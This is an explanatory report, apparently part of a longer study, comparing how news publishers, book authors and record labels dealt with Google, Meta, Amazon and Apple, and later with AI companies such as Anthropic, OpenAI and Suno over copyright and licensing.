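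### Canada: one platform left and one paid

Canada's Online News Act of June 2023 used the same basic procedure. Its timetable was 90 days of bargaining, 120 days of mediation and 45 days of final-offer arbitration (Avarello 2025, *Status Report on the Implementation of the Online News Act 2024-2025*). But the law covered any search engine or social network that made news available and had at least C$1 billion in yearly revenue and 20 million monthly users in Canada, without a minister having to designate it.

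Meta therefore blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in the summer of 2023. Google threatened to do the same in its search engine, but in November it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for five years. In return, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, exempted Google from mandatory bargaining. Canadian officials had earlier estimated that Google might owe about C$172 million a year.

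Google got a known cost instead of an open-ended series of negotiations. The sum was small compared with Canada's total online advertising, which Avarello puts at C$18.1 billion in 2024. Canada has never used its arbitration procedure either, because Google was exempt and Meta carried no news. In both Australia and Canada, arbitration influenced the payments only through the prospect that it would be used.

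### Who received the money

Australia's deals were confidential, but Rod Sims, who had led the competition regulator that designed the code, estimated that they were worth more than A$200 million a year in total. The recipients included the country's largest commercial news companies, News Corp, Nine and Seven. The public broadcaster ABC also received money, which it used to hire more than 50 regional journalists. Platforms could choose their partners, and Facebook refused to make deals with SBS, the other public broadcaster, and The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics.

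Canada's payments are much easier to follow. Google pays the Canadian Journalism Collective, a non-profit that divides the money according to how many full-time staff each outlet employs to produce news. The rules limit the public broadcaster CBC to 7% of the total and other broadcasters to 30%. According to Avarello, 338 news businesses had shared C$55.2 million in initial payments by July 2025. The CBC received C$6.86 million, the newspaper chain Postmedia received C$4.27 million, and one small radio station, Voice of the Shuswap, received C$153.92.

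The collective paid out about 60% of the first year's money before verifying applicants' staff numbers. Legree (2026) reports in *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act* that an auditor found overpayments, including for freelancers who did not qualify. A board member said the collective had recovered nearly all of them, with less than 0.1% of the first year's payments outstanding. In 2026 the fund grew to C$102.5 million. Postmedia, Bell Media, Corus and *The Globe and Mail* together received C$30 million of it.

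Paying outlets by the number of staff spreads the money more widely than private deals did in Australia. But the scheme works as a subsidy for employing journalists rather than a payment for links, because an outlet earns no more if Google's users read more of its articles.

### Australia's levy

In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers. The government could have designated Meta, but Meta might then have blocked news in Australia, as it had in Canada the year before.

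Parliament passed a different law, the News Bargaining Incentive, on 20 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, explains that a large search or social media platform with more than A$250 million in Australian advertising revenue faces a levy of 2.5% on that revenue, whether or not it carries news. The platform can reduce or eliminate the levy by making deals with at least eight Australian news businesses. Each dollar it pays a large publisher reduces the levy by A$1.50, and each dollar it pays a small or medium-sized one reduces it by A$2. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the levy.

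A platform with A$1 billion in advertising revenue would owe a levy of A$25 million. It could cancel the levy by spending about A$16.7 million on deals with large publishers, or A$12.5 million on deals with smaller ones. Paying publishers would therefore be cheaper than paying the levy, and blocking news would not reduce what the platform owes.

AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that the government lowered the limit on any one outlet's share to 17% but restored it to 25% within days, after two of the biggest publishers, Nine and News Corp, objected. The scheme does not cover AI platforms. AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) reports that the final version gives regional journalists and smaller publishers extra weight when the government distributes the levy money.

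### Canada at the end of 2026

Meta was still blocking news in Canada in November 2026, according to Murray's *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* (2026). By then, the dispute had become part of trade negotiations with the United States. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) relays a Politico report, based on one unnamed official, that Canada and Meta were close to an agreement before the trade talks collapsed in August. Under the reported agreement, Meta would have restored news, pursued commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective in exchange for an exemption from the Online News Act.

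The culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss the talks. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Meta executive who hoped that a trade agreement would bring news back by the end of the year. In its letter *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), the Canadian trade union Unifor urged Miller in December not to exempt Meta.

Critics of the reported deal object that Meta would again choose which publishers to pay, and how much. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026), a post on a Canadian media policy blog, argues that the deal would put publishers back where they were before the Act, except that Meta would now buy articles for its AI products. The post also notes that the CRTC has spent more than nine months on a complaint that Meta lets some minor outlets post news while blocking established ones.

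The Act remains in force, and Google's agreement runs until 2029. Legree (2026), in *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift away*, reported that the head of the publishers' association News Media Canada saw no sign in August that the government was abandoning the law. But Miller has since conceded that the Act and a similar law on streaming "haven’t worked in the time frame we hoped they would". Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, argues that the government has largely given up on making platforms pay. The government's 2026 budget included about C$1.5 billion of public money for culture and news, a third of it in tax credits for employing journalists.

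### Why the platform's exit mattered most

Meta has blocked news in Canada for more than three years, which suggests that news is worth little to its business there. Google had more to lose because its search engine would be worse without news, so it agreed to pay. Since both companies faced the same law at the same time, Canada is the best evidence that the outcome depended on how much a platform would lose by dropping news.

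Spain fits the same explanation, because Google could close an unprofitable service and keep its search engine. German publishers had failed to stay united because each could gain readers by giving in. Spain solved that problem, but unity helped its publishers little once Google no longer needed a licence from any of them.

Australia's first code appears to be an exception, since Meta paid even though it could have left. But Meta could avoid designation by making a limited number of deals on terms it chose, whereas in Canada any eligible publisher could demand to bargain. Meta had also become less interested in news by 2023, so the difference between the two laws may not fully explain why it responded differently. The Australian payments lasted only until Meta chose to stop making them.

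Platforms cannot avoid the new Australian levy by blocking news, because they owe the same amount whether or not they carry any. Meta calls the levy a discriminatory tax, and the lack of any link between the payment and the use of news gives it some grounds for calling it a tax. Platforms can still ask the US government to oppose such a law. Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

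## What did authors and publishers gain by fighting book scanning and cheap e-books?

Google copied whole books without asking and showed short excerpts from them, which went further than showing the sentence or two of news articles that newspapers wanted it to pay for. Authors fought the copying in court for ten years and won no payment for it. The largest publishers were also fighting Amazon over cheap e-books. They secured higher prices for about two years but then faced a price-fixing case.

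### Scanning the libraries

In December 2004 Google announced agreements with several large research libraries to scan their collections. Its software turned the page images into text, so anyone could search every word of every book. Readers could see all of an out-of-copyright book, but only "snippets" of other books, a few lines around their search terms.

Google limited its snippets so that nobody could piece a book together from them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Another Page in the Google Books Saga* (2015) explains that Google blocked one page in ten and one snippet on each remaining page. It showed no snippets from works such as cookbooks, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted. Google also gave each library a digital copy of the books that library had lent to Google.

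Authors and publishers sued Google over its book scanning in 2005, in two related cases. The authors wanted damages and a court order to stop it, while the publishers asked only for the order. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, argued that many readers would find all they needed on Google and never buy the book. Google's main defence was fair use, and it argued that search would help people discover and buy books.

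### How the Book Rights Registry would have worked

The two sides proposed a settlement in October 2008 and amended it a year later after hundreds of objections. The authors' case was a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The settlement would therefore bind every owner of a US copyright in the books it covered, except those who opted out.

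Google would have gained much more than permission to show snippets. It could have sold subscriptions to the whole collection, access to single books, and advertising. A new licensing consortium, the Book Rights Registry, would have collected the owners' share. Its board would have had equal numbers of author and publisher representatives, and Google would have paid $34.5 million to set it up and notify the owners. The money would have moved in three steps:

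1. Google would sell access to a book, keep 10% for its costs, and send 70% of the rest to the Registry. On a $10 sale, the Registry would receive $6.30.
2. The Registry would pay the author and publisher, if they had registered.
3. If nobody had registered, the Registry would hold the money and look for the owner. After five years it could spend some of the unclaimed money on the search, and after ten years the remainder could go to literary charities.

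Google needed the owner's permission to display a book that was still in print, but it could display and sell an out-of-print book until the owner objected.

The rule for out-of-print books mattered most for orphan works, copyrighted works whose owners cannot be found. A library or company cannot get permission to use one, and if it uses the work anyway, the owner may turn up and claim statutory damages. The settlement would have removed that risk for Google, and an independent trustee would have made pricing decisions for the missing owners.

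### Why the judge refused it

Denny Chin (2011), in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, accepted that experienced lawyers had negotiated in good faith and that the money was reasonable. He still rejected the settlement. The court had received about 500 submissions, most of them hostile, and some 6,800 members of the class had opted out. His main objections were these:

- The lawsuit was about scanning and snippets. The settlement would have let Google sell complete books, which it admitted it could not have defended in court.
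- Owners who did nothing would have licensed their books. People who ignore an ordinary class action give up a claim for past harm, but these owners would also have given up control over future sales.
- The named plaintiffs did not speak for everyone. Many academic authors wanted orphan works to be free to read. The missing owners had nobody on their side, since Google would have had more books to sell if fewer owners came forward.
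- Only Google would have been safe from lawsuits over orphan works. The contract was non-exclusive, but no competitor could get a missing owner's permission.
- Congress, not a group of private companies and authors, should decide who looks after orphan works.

One objector showed how easily Google might have mistaken a book for an orphan work. Her late grandfather had self-published a memoir in 1988, and his three daughters owned the copyright. The family knew this, but Google would probably have failed to trace the daughters.

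The Justice Department had argued that nobody selling an incomplete collection could compete with someone selling a complete one. The owners of pressplay and MusicNet had already discovered this in music.

Chin suggested that the parties make the settlement opt-in. That would have answered most of the objections, but the collection would have lost its orphan works, because their owners could not be found to opt in. Those were the works that Google could not obtain through ordinary contracts. The parties never agreed on a new version of the settlement.

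Congress has not solved the problem left to it. It considered bills on orphan works in 2006 and 2008 but passed neither, and it has passed none since. By contrast, it had acted within a year of the piano-roll decision. Still, Chin had good reason to worry about giving Google a privilege nobody else could have. The settlement could protect only Google and those who dealt with it, while Congress could have offered the same licence to every library and company.

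### What authors got instead

The publishers settled their own case in October 2012 and kept the financial terms private. Each publisher could choose whether to leave its books in Google's collection. The authors continued their lawsuit, and in 2013 Judge Chin ruled that Google's scanning was fair use.

The appeals court agreed in October 2015, holding that the scanning, the search function and the snippets were all lawful (Justia, *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc*, 2015). Google had copied entire books, but it used the copies to tell people which books contained their search terms, and the snippets showed too little text to replace the book. According to the Association of Research Libraries, the authors had also argued that Google had deprived them of the chance to sell licences for search. The court replied that copyright does not give an author the exclusive right to supply information about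 a book. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

| | Proposed settlement | After the 2015 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Books already scanned | $60 to $300 for each book claimed | Nothing |
| Search and snippets | A share of the advertising revenue | Nothing |
| Sale of whole books | 63% of revenue, with out-of-print books on sale unless the owner objected | Google needs the owner's permission |
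| Orphan works | On sale to readers and libraries | Searchable only |

Google had promised at least $45 million for books it had already scanned. If we ignore smaller payments for forewords and essays, that would have paid $60 each for 750,000 books, and Google would have had to add money if owners claimed more. If owners had claimed 150,000 books or fewer, each book would have earned the maximum of $300.

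The $60 offer was less than a tenth of the $750 minimum for statutory damages, so it looked poor to anyone who expected to win, but it looks better now that the authors have lost. They kept the right to sell their e-books on their own terms, which was worth a lot to a popular novelist and very little to the author of a forgotten monograph. Authors received no large class settlement over copied books until their case against Anthropic.

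Readers lost more than authors did. Google had scanned more than 40 million books by 2019, but most people can read only a few lines at a time from the copyrighted ones.

### Did scanning reduce print sales?

Harvard's caution about lawsuits made it possible to test Google's claim that search increases book sales. The university let Google scan only books out of copyright, which for American titles meant those published before 1923. Google worked through the library roughly shelf by shelf between 2005 and 2009, so when a book went online depended mainly on its place on the shelves rather than its sales.

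*Digitization and the Market for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2023) compared how each book's sales changed after Google scanned it with changes over the same years for books that Google never scanned or scanned later. The data covered American print sales of 9,204 English-language titles, of which Google scanned 3,267.

Scanning raised print sales by an estimated 4.8%. It also raised the chance that a book would sell at least one copy in a given year by 7.7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 16%. Loans from Harvard's libraries fell by about 5%, so some people read the free version instead of borrowing the book.

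After scanning began, sales rose by over 30% for titles that had sold between one and 500 copies in the previous two years, while sales of more popular titles did not change significantly. About half of the overall increase came from new editions. Small publishers brought out nearly all of these, probably because Google had helped them find forgotten books worth reprinting.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, *Digitization and the Demand for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2019), estimated the increase at about 35%. One alternative calculation in the published version still gives roughly that figure, with a wide margin of error. Percentage changes are hard to estimate here because most of the books sold no copies in a typical year.

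Nagaraj and Reimers also estimate that publishers gained about $3,750 per book, compared with a scanning cost of about $16. The $3,750 figure is probably far too high. They applied a 5% increase to average sales of about 5,000 copies, but a few bestsellers account for most of that average, and bestsellers did not benefit.

The Harvard books were a demanding test in one way, because people could read them free from beginning to end, and a snippet is a much poorer substitute for a book. But the new editions appeared because any publisher could reprint these books without permission, which isn't true of a copyrighted novel. The study makes it unlikely that snippets did much damage to obscure books, but it can't show how they affected the authors who sued.

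### Apple and the $9.99 e-book

Publishers had a stronger commercial reason to worry about Amazon. When Amazon launched the Kindle e-reader in November 2007, it priced e-book editions of new releases and bestsellers at $9.99, often at or below what it paid for them, to sell the device. North American e-book revenue was $70 million that year, compared with about $30 billion for printed trade (general-interest) books. But by late 2009 Amazon was selling 90% of e-books.

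Amazon paid publishers the full wholesale price for the e-books it sold at $9.99, so they were not losing money on these sales. But they feared that readers would come to expect new books to cost $9.99, when many hardbacks cost $30. They also expected Amazon to demand lower wholesale prices later, or to sign up authors directly. *United States v. Apple, Inc.* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2015) describes how the heads of the six largest publishers discussed the problem at private dinners about once a quarter, without their lawyers.

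The publishers first responded by delaying e-books. By December 2009, four of the six had announced plans to hold some back until the hardback had been on sale for a while. Their own staff warned that this would encourage piracy and annoy Kindle owners. The delay may not have protected hardback sales, since Nagaraj and Reimers cite a 2019 study by Chen, Hu and Smith which found that having an e-book available had no effect on print sales.

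Apple then offered publishers another option. It was about to launch the iPad and wanted to sell e-books without losing money on them as Amazon did. Under its "agency" model, the publisher would set the retail price, up to a cap, and Apple would take a 30% commission. Apple also asked for a most-favoured-nation clause, which required a publisher to match the lower price in Apple's store if another shop sold a new release for less. The table shows the arithmetic for a new book with a $25 hardback edition and a wholesale price of $12.50.

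| | Reader pays | Publisher receives | Retailer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, wholesale model | $9.99 | $12.50 | −$2.51 |
| Apple, at its price cap | $12.99 | $9.09 | $3.90 |
| Apple, matching Amazon's price | $9.99 | $6.99 | $3.00 |

A publisher that signed with Apple while Amazon kept charging $9.99 would end up in the bottom row, with the least money and no control over prices. The publisher therefore had to make Amazon accept the agency model too, and none dared to try that alone. Apple kept each publisher informed of how many others had signed. Five of the six signed in time for the iPad announcement in January 2010, and Random House stayed out.

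The next day the head of Macmillan, one of the five, flew to Seattle. He told Amazon to accept the agency model or wait seven months for Macmillan's new e-books. Amazon stopped selling Macmillan's print and Kindle books but gave in within about a week.

Over the following year, the five publishers' e-book prices rose by an average of 23.9%, and by 40.4% for bestsellers. One expert for the government estimated that the change reduced the number of e-books the publishers sold by 12.9%, and another estimated 14.5%. The publishers also earned less on each copy of a new release. For the book in the table, selling 14.5% fewer copies would have cut the publisher's e-book revenue by about 38%. The publishers accepted this loss to protect hardback prices and weaken Amazon.

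The Justice Department and a group of states sued in April 2012. All five publishers settled and agreed to let retailers discount e-books again for a time. Apple went to trial and lost, then lost its appeal in 2015 by two votes to one. It paid $450 million, mostly to people who had bought e-books.

Judge Jacobs argued in dissent that the agreement had broken Amazon's hold on the market, since its share had fallen from 90% to 60%. The majority called this reasoning "marketplace vigilantism" and pointed out that the bookseller Barnes & Noble had launched an e-reader before Apple arrived. The majority's argument is stronger, because Apple could have entered the market without arranging for its competitors to raise their prices. But Jacobs was right that no publisher could have changed Amazon's prices on its own in 2010.

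From 2014 the large publishers legally got most of what they had earlier conspired to get, by negotiating new agency contracts with Amazon one at a time. Their e-book prices rose again. By the publishers' counts, e-books reached a little over a fifth of American trade revenue at about that time and later fell to roughly a tenth. Those counts miss many of the cheap self-published novels sold through Amazon, so they understate how much people read on screens. Higher prices probably helped print keep its lead, though many readers also preferred paper.

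### Lending scanned books

Publishers had more success against copies that people could read in full. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, scanned printed books and lent the scans online, normally lending no more copies at once than it had on its shelves. Four large publishers sued the Archive in 2020 over 127 books, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024).

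The appeals court that had ruled for Google ruled against the Internet Archive in September 2024. Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* notes that all four fair use factors favoured the publishers, which leaves little hope for controlled digital lending on a large scale. Google showed users where to find a passage, but the Archive let them read the whole book, so they didn't need the e-book that publishers license to libraries.

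### The photocopying licence that lasted

Publishers of scientific journals had faced a similar problem with the photocopier. In 1973 a federal court ruled 4–3 that government medical libraries could copy articles for researchers without paying, and the Supreme Court split evenly on the appeal. Congress recommended that the publishers set up an efficient way to sell permission to copy. Publishers, authors and users founded the Copyright Clearance Center in 1977.

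Pierre Leval (1992), in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc*, describes how the Copyright Clearance Center's licences developed. At first a company reported each article it copied and paid the fee printed on the first page, which was $2 and later $3 for the *Journal of Catalysis*. Companies complained that the reports could reveal their research plans to competitors and that keeping the records cost too much. In 1983 the Center stopped asking for article titles and introduced an annual blanket licence for internal copying. It surveyed a company's copying for a limited period and estimated the yearly fee from the survey and the number of employees. Each publisher still set its own fees.

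By January 1991 more than 100 companies had the annual licence, including eleven large oil companies, but Texaco did not. Its libraries circulated journals among its 400 to 500 scientists and engineers so that they could photocopy whatever they wanted to keep. Eighty-three publishers sued Texaco. To save time, the two sides picked one Texaco chemist and tried the case on eight items from his files.

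Leval ruled that the copying was not fair use, and the appeals court agreed in 1994. The Clearance Center's existence helped the publishers win because Texaco could easily have bought a licence through it. The copying therefore cost the publishers licence fees as well as subscriptions, and this market harm counted against Texaco under the fourth fair use factor. Texaco then settled and took a licence.

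Critics call this reasoning circular, because publishers lose licence fees only if the copying needs a licence, which was the question before the court. When the Center later tried to sell licences to federal agencies, a Justice Department memorandum by Moss (1999), *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials Invariably is a "Fair Use"*, warned agencies not to pay for copying that was already lawful, because if enough of them paid, a court might conclude that everyone should.

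Copyright Clearance Center's *Creating Solutions* (2021) reports that the Center still offers the licence the court relied on. The ruling strengthened an already growing business, which had collected about $27 million in fees by the end of 1989.

### Why one collective licence lasted and the other failed

Leval also wrote the 2015 opinion in Google's favour, so the different results don't come from judges with opposite views of copyright. Texaco's scientists used their photocopies as they would have used extra copies of the journal, so Texaco needed a licence for the copying it was already doing. Google turned out not to need a licence for search because its users got search results, which no publisher was selling.

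That explains why authors could not charge for search, but not why the Registry failed, since it would also have sold complete books, and Google did need permission for those. The more important difference is that publishers chose to join the Clearance Center, so it could start work without a judge's approval. The Registry would have included everyone who did not object, and only a court or Congress could give it that power.

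The Clearance Center could rely on rights holders to join voluntarily because few people owned what it wanted to license. Scientists who published in the *Journal of Catalysis* signed their copyright over to the publisher without payment, and one publisher's signature could license every article in 105 journals. Rights in old books are scattered among authors, heirs and publishers, some of whom don't know what they own. A voluntary registry would have started with large gaps, and Chin rejected the settlement because it would have filled them without the owners' consent.

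The Center also sold the same licence to any company, whereas the Registry's most valuable licence would have gone only to Google. The Center's publishers set their fees separately, which made it harder to accuse them of fixing prices. The Center can leave out any work whose owner has not joined, so it has never had to work out how to license such works, the problem that made the Registry so ambitious.

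## Did these industries act differently when generative AI arrived?

Google's 2015 victory meant that a company could copy millions of whole books to build something that did not replace them. Seven years later, companies that had copied a large part of the public internet began selling generative AI, software that produces text, songs or pictures on request. This was the second digital shock in about 25 years for record labels, publishers and newspapers, so their response is the most direct test of what they learned from the first. They sued again, and most of the suits are still open. But some rights holders also licensed their work to companies they were suing, and authors got about $3,000 a book from one AI company, 50 times the minimum Google had offered.

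A company trains an AI model by copying a huge collection of works and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of a text or recording well. The model can sometimes reproduce passages from those works, but most users want something new from it. People go to Suno, an AI music service, for new songs rather than the labels' own recordings that Napster's users wanted.

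### Why AI developers think training is fair use

AI developers describe training as analysis. They say a model learns patterns such as grammar, facts and chord sequences, which copyright does not protect, and that nobody reads or listens to the copies. Courts call a use transformative when it gives a work a new purpose. In *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI, a technology trade group told the judge that training is "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate". Library associations, law professors and the EFF also support OpenAI's defence (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

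The developers add that models rarely repeat their training data. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), published by PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. At that rate, a service that handled a billion chats a day would still produce about 1,200 verbatim outputs daily. The count comes from the defendant and excludes close paraphrases, which might replace an article just as well.

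Developers can also argue that nobody could negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages, so requiring a licence for each one would in effect forbid much of the training. If a publisher complains of lost licence fees, developers can call that complaint circular, as critics of the Texaco ruling did.

Rights holders reasonably reply that Google's snippets could not compete with a thriller, but a model trained on thrillers can write more of them. Lawyers call this harm market dilution. Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about it in the same week of June 2025. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competitors. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected the comparison and wrote that dilution would often defeat a fair use defence. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought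 too little evidence of dilution.

The US government has not been consistent either. The Copyright Office's 2025 report on training concluded that large-scale commercial use of copyrighted works to make competing ones goes beyond established limits, especially when the works were accessed illegally, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026). But in September 2026 the Trump administration sided with OpenAI in the *Times* case, AFP reported in *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026).

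In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Dilution therefore seems to have taken little genuine listening from other musicians so far, although Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so they may do better elsewhere. Fraud can hurt musicians even when nobody listens, because a service that pays pro rata gives fake plays a share of the royalty pool unless it catches them.

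### What Anthropic paid for

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in August 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not. He then allowed the authors to sue over the pirated copies on behalf of everyone in the same position.

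That second decision made the case dangerous for Anthropic because the class covered about 482,000 books. Statutory damages would have come to at least $362 million, and up to $72 billion if a jury found that the company had acted wilfully. In September 2025, three months before the trial was due, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. AP (2026) reported that a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books.

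Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion because of how it had obtained the books, although people often describe it as payment for training Claude on them. Under Alsup's reasoning, a competitor that bought a second-hand copy of every title and scanned it would owe the authors nothing. The $3,000 is therefore a poor guide to what a training licence is worth. A better guide is an offer that HarperCollins brought to its authors in 2024 from an AI company, reportedly Microsoft. The company would pay $5,000 a title for three years, which authors who agreed would split equally with HarperCollins.

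Most of the pirated copies brought no payment, because many were duplicates and the class included only books with a standard identifying number whose owners had registered the US copyright in time. These limits help explain the high rate of claims. The authors' lawyers in the Anthropic case started from a list of registered books, while the Book Rights Registry would have had to trace the owners of forgotten ones. The settlement also avoided the main objection to Google's, because it paid for past copying and gave Anthropic no rights over future sales or training.

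The authors' lawyers received about $101.5 million, or 7% of the fund, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected in the last full week of November 2026, according to the website Anthropic Copyright Settlement. Authors and publishers have to divide each award between them. A textbook authors' association complained to the judge in October that the process for settling disputes was confusing and favored publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026).

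Two large music publishers have not accepted Alsup's distinction. In a 2026 suit over lyrics and sheet music, they object to Anthropic's scanning of physical copies as well as to its downloads (Law360, *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*). Another judge could disagree with Alsup, and no appeals court reviewed his ruling because Anthropic settled.

### Suno and Udio

In June 2024 the three major record labels sued Suno and its smaller competitor Udio for training on their recordings. Universal settled with Udio and licensed it on 29 October 2025. Warner made deals with Udio on 19 November and with Suno on 25 November. But Sony had licensed neither by autumn 2026. Moon (2026), in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*, reported in July that Sony had sued Udio a second time.

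The licences came with restrictions. Udio stopped letting people download the songs they had made as soon as it announced the Universal deal, because Universal wanted the songs to stay inside Udio's service. Suno kept downloads but capped subscribers' monthly downloads. These limits resemble the tethered downloads of pressplay and MusicNet, but the labels now have an additional reason for them, because a song that leaves Suno can go onto Spotify and compete with theirs.

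On 9 September 2026 Suno released its v6 models and retired the old ones. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026) quotes a Suno executive who said the company had trained v6 from scratch, without data from Universal or Sony. Suno licensed some of the training material from the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe. It makes two versions of each song, and it also used records of which one customers preferred.

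Nine days later, Universal and Sony sued Suno again. They argue that v6 still benefits from their music, because the songs and preferences came from older models trained on unlicensed recordings. AI companies make a related complaint about rivals that train on their models' outputs, known as distillation. The labels' claim about v6 looks harder to win than their claim about the older models, because copyright forbids copying a recording, and noting which version of a song a listener preferred doesn't copy one.

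The second suit matters more because it is much larger. The first case covers 560 recordings, with maximum statutory damages of $84 million. The second lists 60,202, for a maximum of about $9 billion. Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025, so it could survive losing the first case but perhaps not the second. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains that the judge had refused to let the labels add these recordings to the original case and pointed them to a parallel case.

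Suno admits that it used a program to download training audio from YouTube, and it pleads fair use. It also accuses the labels of trying to extend an unlawful monopoly over music. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno wants the second suit to wait until the judge has ruled on fair use in the first. Motions for that ruling are due on 22 June 2027, three years after the labels first sued.

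The Munich Regional Court has already ruled against Suno, finding in July 2026 that it had infringed copyright in six compositions. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that the court applied American law to copies Suno had made in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence on those facts. The ruling is not final and does not bind American judges. Collecting societies in Denmark and Canada have also sued Suno, and the publisher Round Hill Music is seeking damages that it says could exceed $1 billion.

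### Were the deals really faster?

Whether the labels moved faster this time depends on which events one compares. They look much faster in the usual comparison, which sets the roughly 40 months between the Napster suit and Apple's store against the 16 months between the Suno and Udio suits and the first licence. But a signed contract is easier to produce than a working store with music from every major label.

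| Labels sue | Later event | Months between |
|---|---|---|
| MP3.com, January 2000 | Universal settles with MP3.com and licenses it, November 2000 | 10 |
| Napster, December 1999 | pressplay and MusicNet open, each without some majors, December 2001 | 24 |
| Napster, December 1999 | Apple's store opens with all five majors, April 2003 | 40 |
| Suno and Udio, June 2024 | Universal licenses Udio, October 2025 | 16 |
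| Suno and Udio, June 2024 | Suno releases v6 with one of the three majors, September 2026 | 27 |

Suno's v6 lacks two of the three major labels and took about as long to arrive as pressplay and MusicNet did, so it resembles those services more than Apple's store. As the MP3.com row shows, the labels were already willing to license in 2000 once a company had the money to settle, which makes it harder to argue that they have since learned to.

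One difference remains after these adjustments. Universal licensed MP3.com after a judge found the company liable, but Universal and Warner made their deals with Udio and Suno before any court had ruled on fair use in those cases.

### Who gets the licence money

When a label licenses a recording, the musicians on it may not be paid. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and two Warner labels on behalf of session musicians, who usually have no claim to streaming royalties. The union says the labels licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without telling it or paying the musicians.

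The case depends on one clause of the union's contract with the labels. Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, explains that the clause requires notice and payment when a label puts a recording to a "new use". The union says training an AI model is a new use. In August, the labels asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the contract sets no rate for AI and that the two sides should settle the question in contract talks.

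The union's most effective point is that the labels have been inconsistent. When they sued Suno and Udio, they said AI was harming human creators, but according to the union they now claim that some of those creators are owed nothing from the licences. This does not settle what the contract means, and a clause written for other kinds of reuse may not fit AI training. If the case goes ahead, the labels might have to disclose the licences and list the recordings they covered, and musicians would learn much more than they know now.

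Featured artists have complained too. In June 2026, groups representing artists, songwriters and managers jointly objected in writing to arrangements that include people's work by default and to pressure to accept AI uses without clear terms.

### News publishers sold licences before they sued

In news, licensing came before litigation, the reverse of the order in music. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, and Axel Springer, which had fought Google over excerpts in Germany, signed a deal with OpenAI that December. Two weeks later, after months of unsuccessful talks, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

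More publishers signed deals with OpenAI while the case went on, including the *Financial Times*, *The Atlantic*, Vox Media, Condé Nast and *The Washington Post*. News Corp's agreement of May 2024 could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. The *Times* itself licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025 for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. That is about 1% of the company's revenue, so AI licences are far from replacing the advertising revenue newspapers lost.

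AI companies use news in two ways, and the difference affects what a publisher can sell. They train models on old articles, most of which they have already copied. Their chatbots can also look up current web pages to answer a question. For this second use, a company needs new articles as they are published, and a publisher can try to block the company's software or charge for access.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made the same distinction in a brief that supports neither side in the *Times* case. It argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. This middle position is sensible because an answer built from this morning's article can replace a visit to the newspaper's website, which is much closer than training is to the harm that publishers attributed to Google News.

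The *Times* and other news organisations are seeking damages for 10.8 million works. If each work qualified separately for the $750 minimum, the damages would total at least $8.1 billion. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers told the judge OpenAI and Microsoft want to copy entire articles freely. Both sides have asked for a ruling without a trial, and Rijo reported on 2 November 2026 that the judge had not yet decided.

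### Peukert's case for a statutory licence

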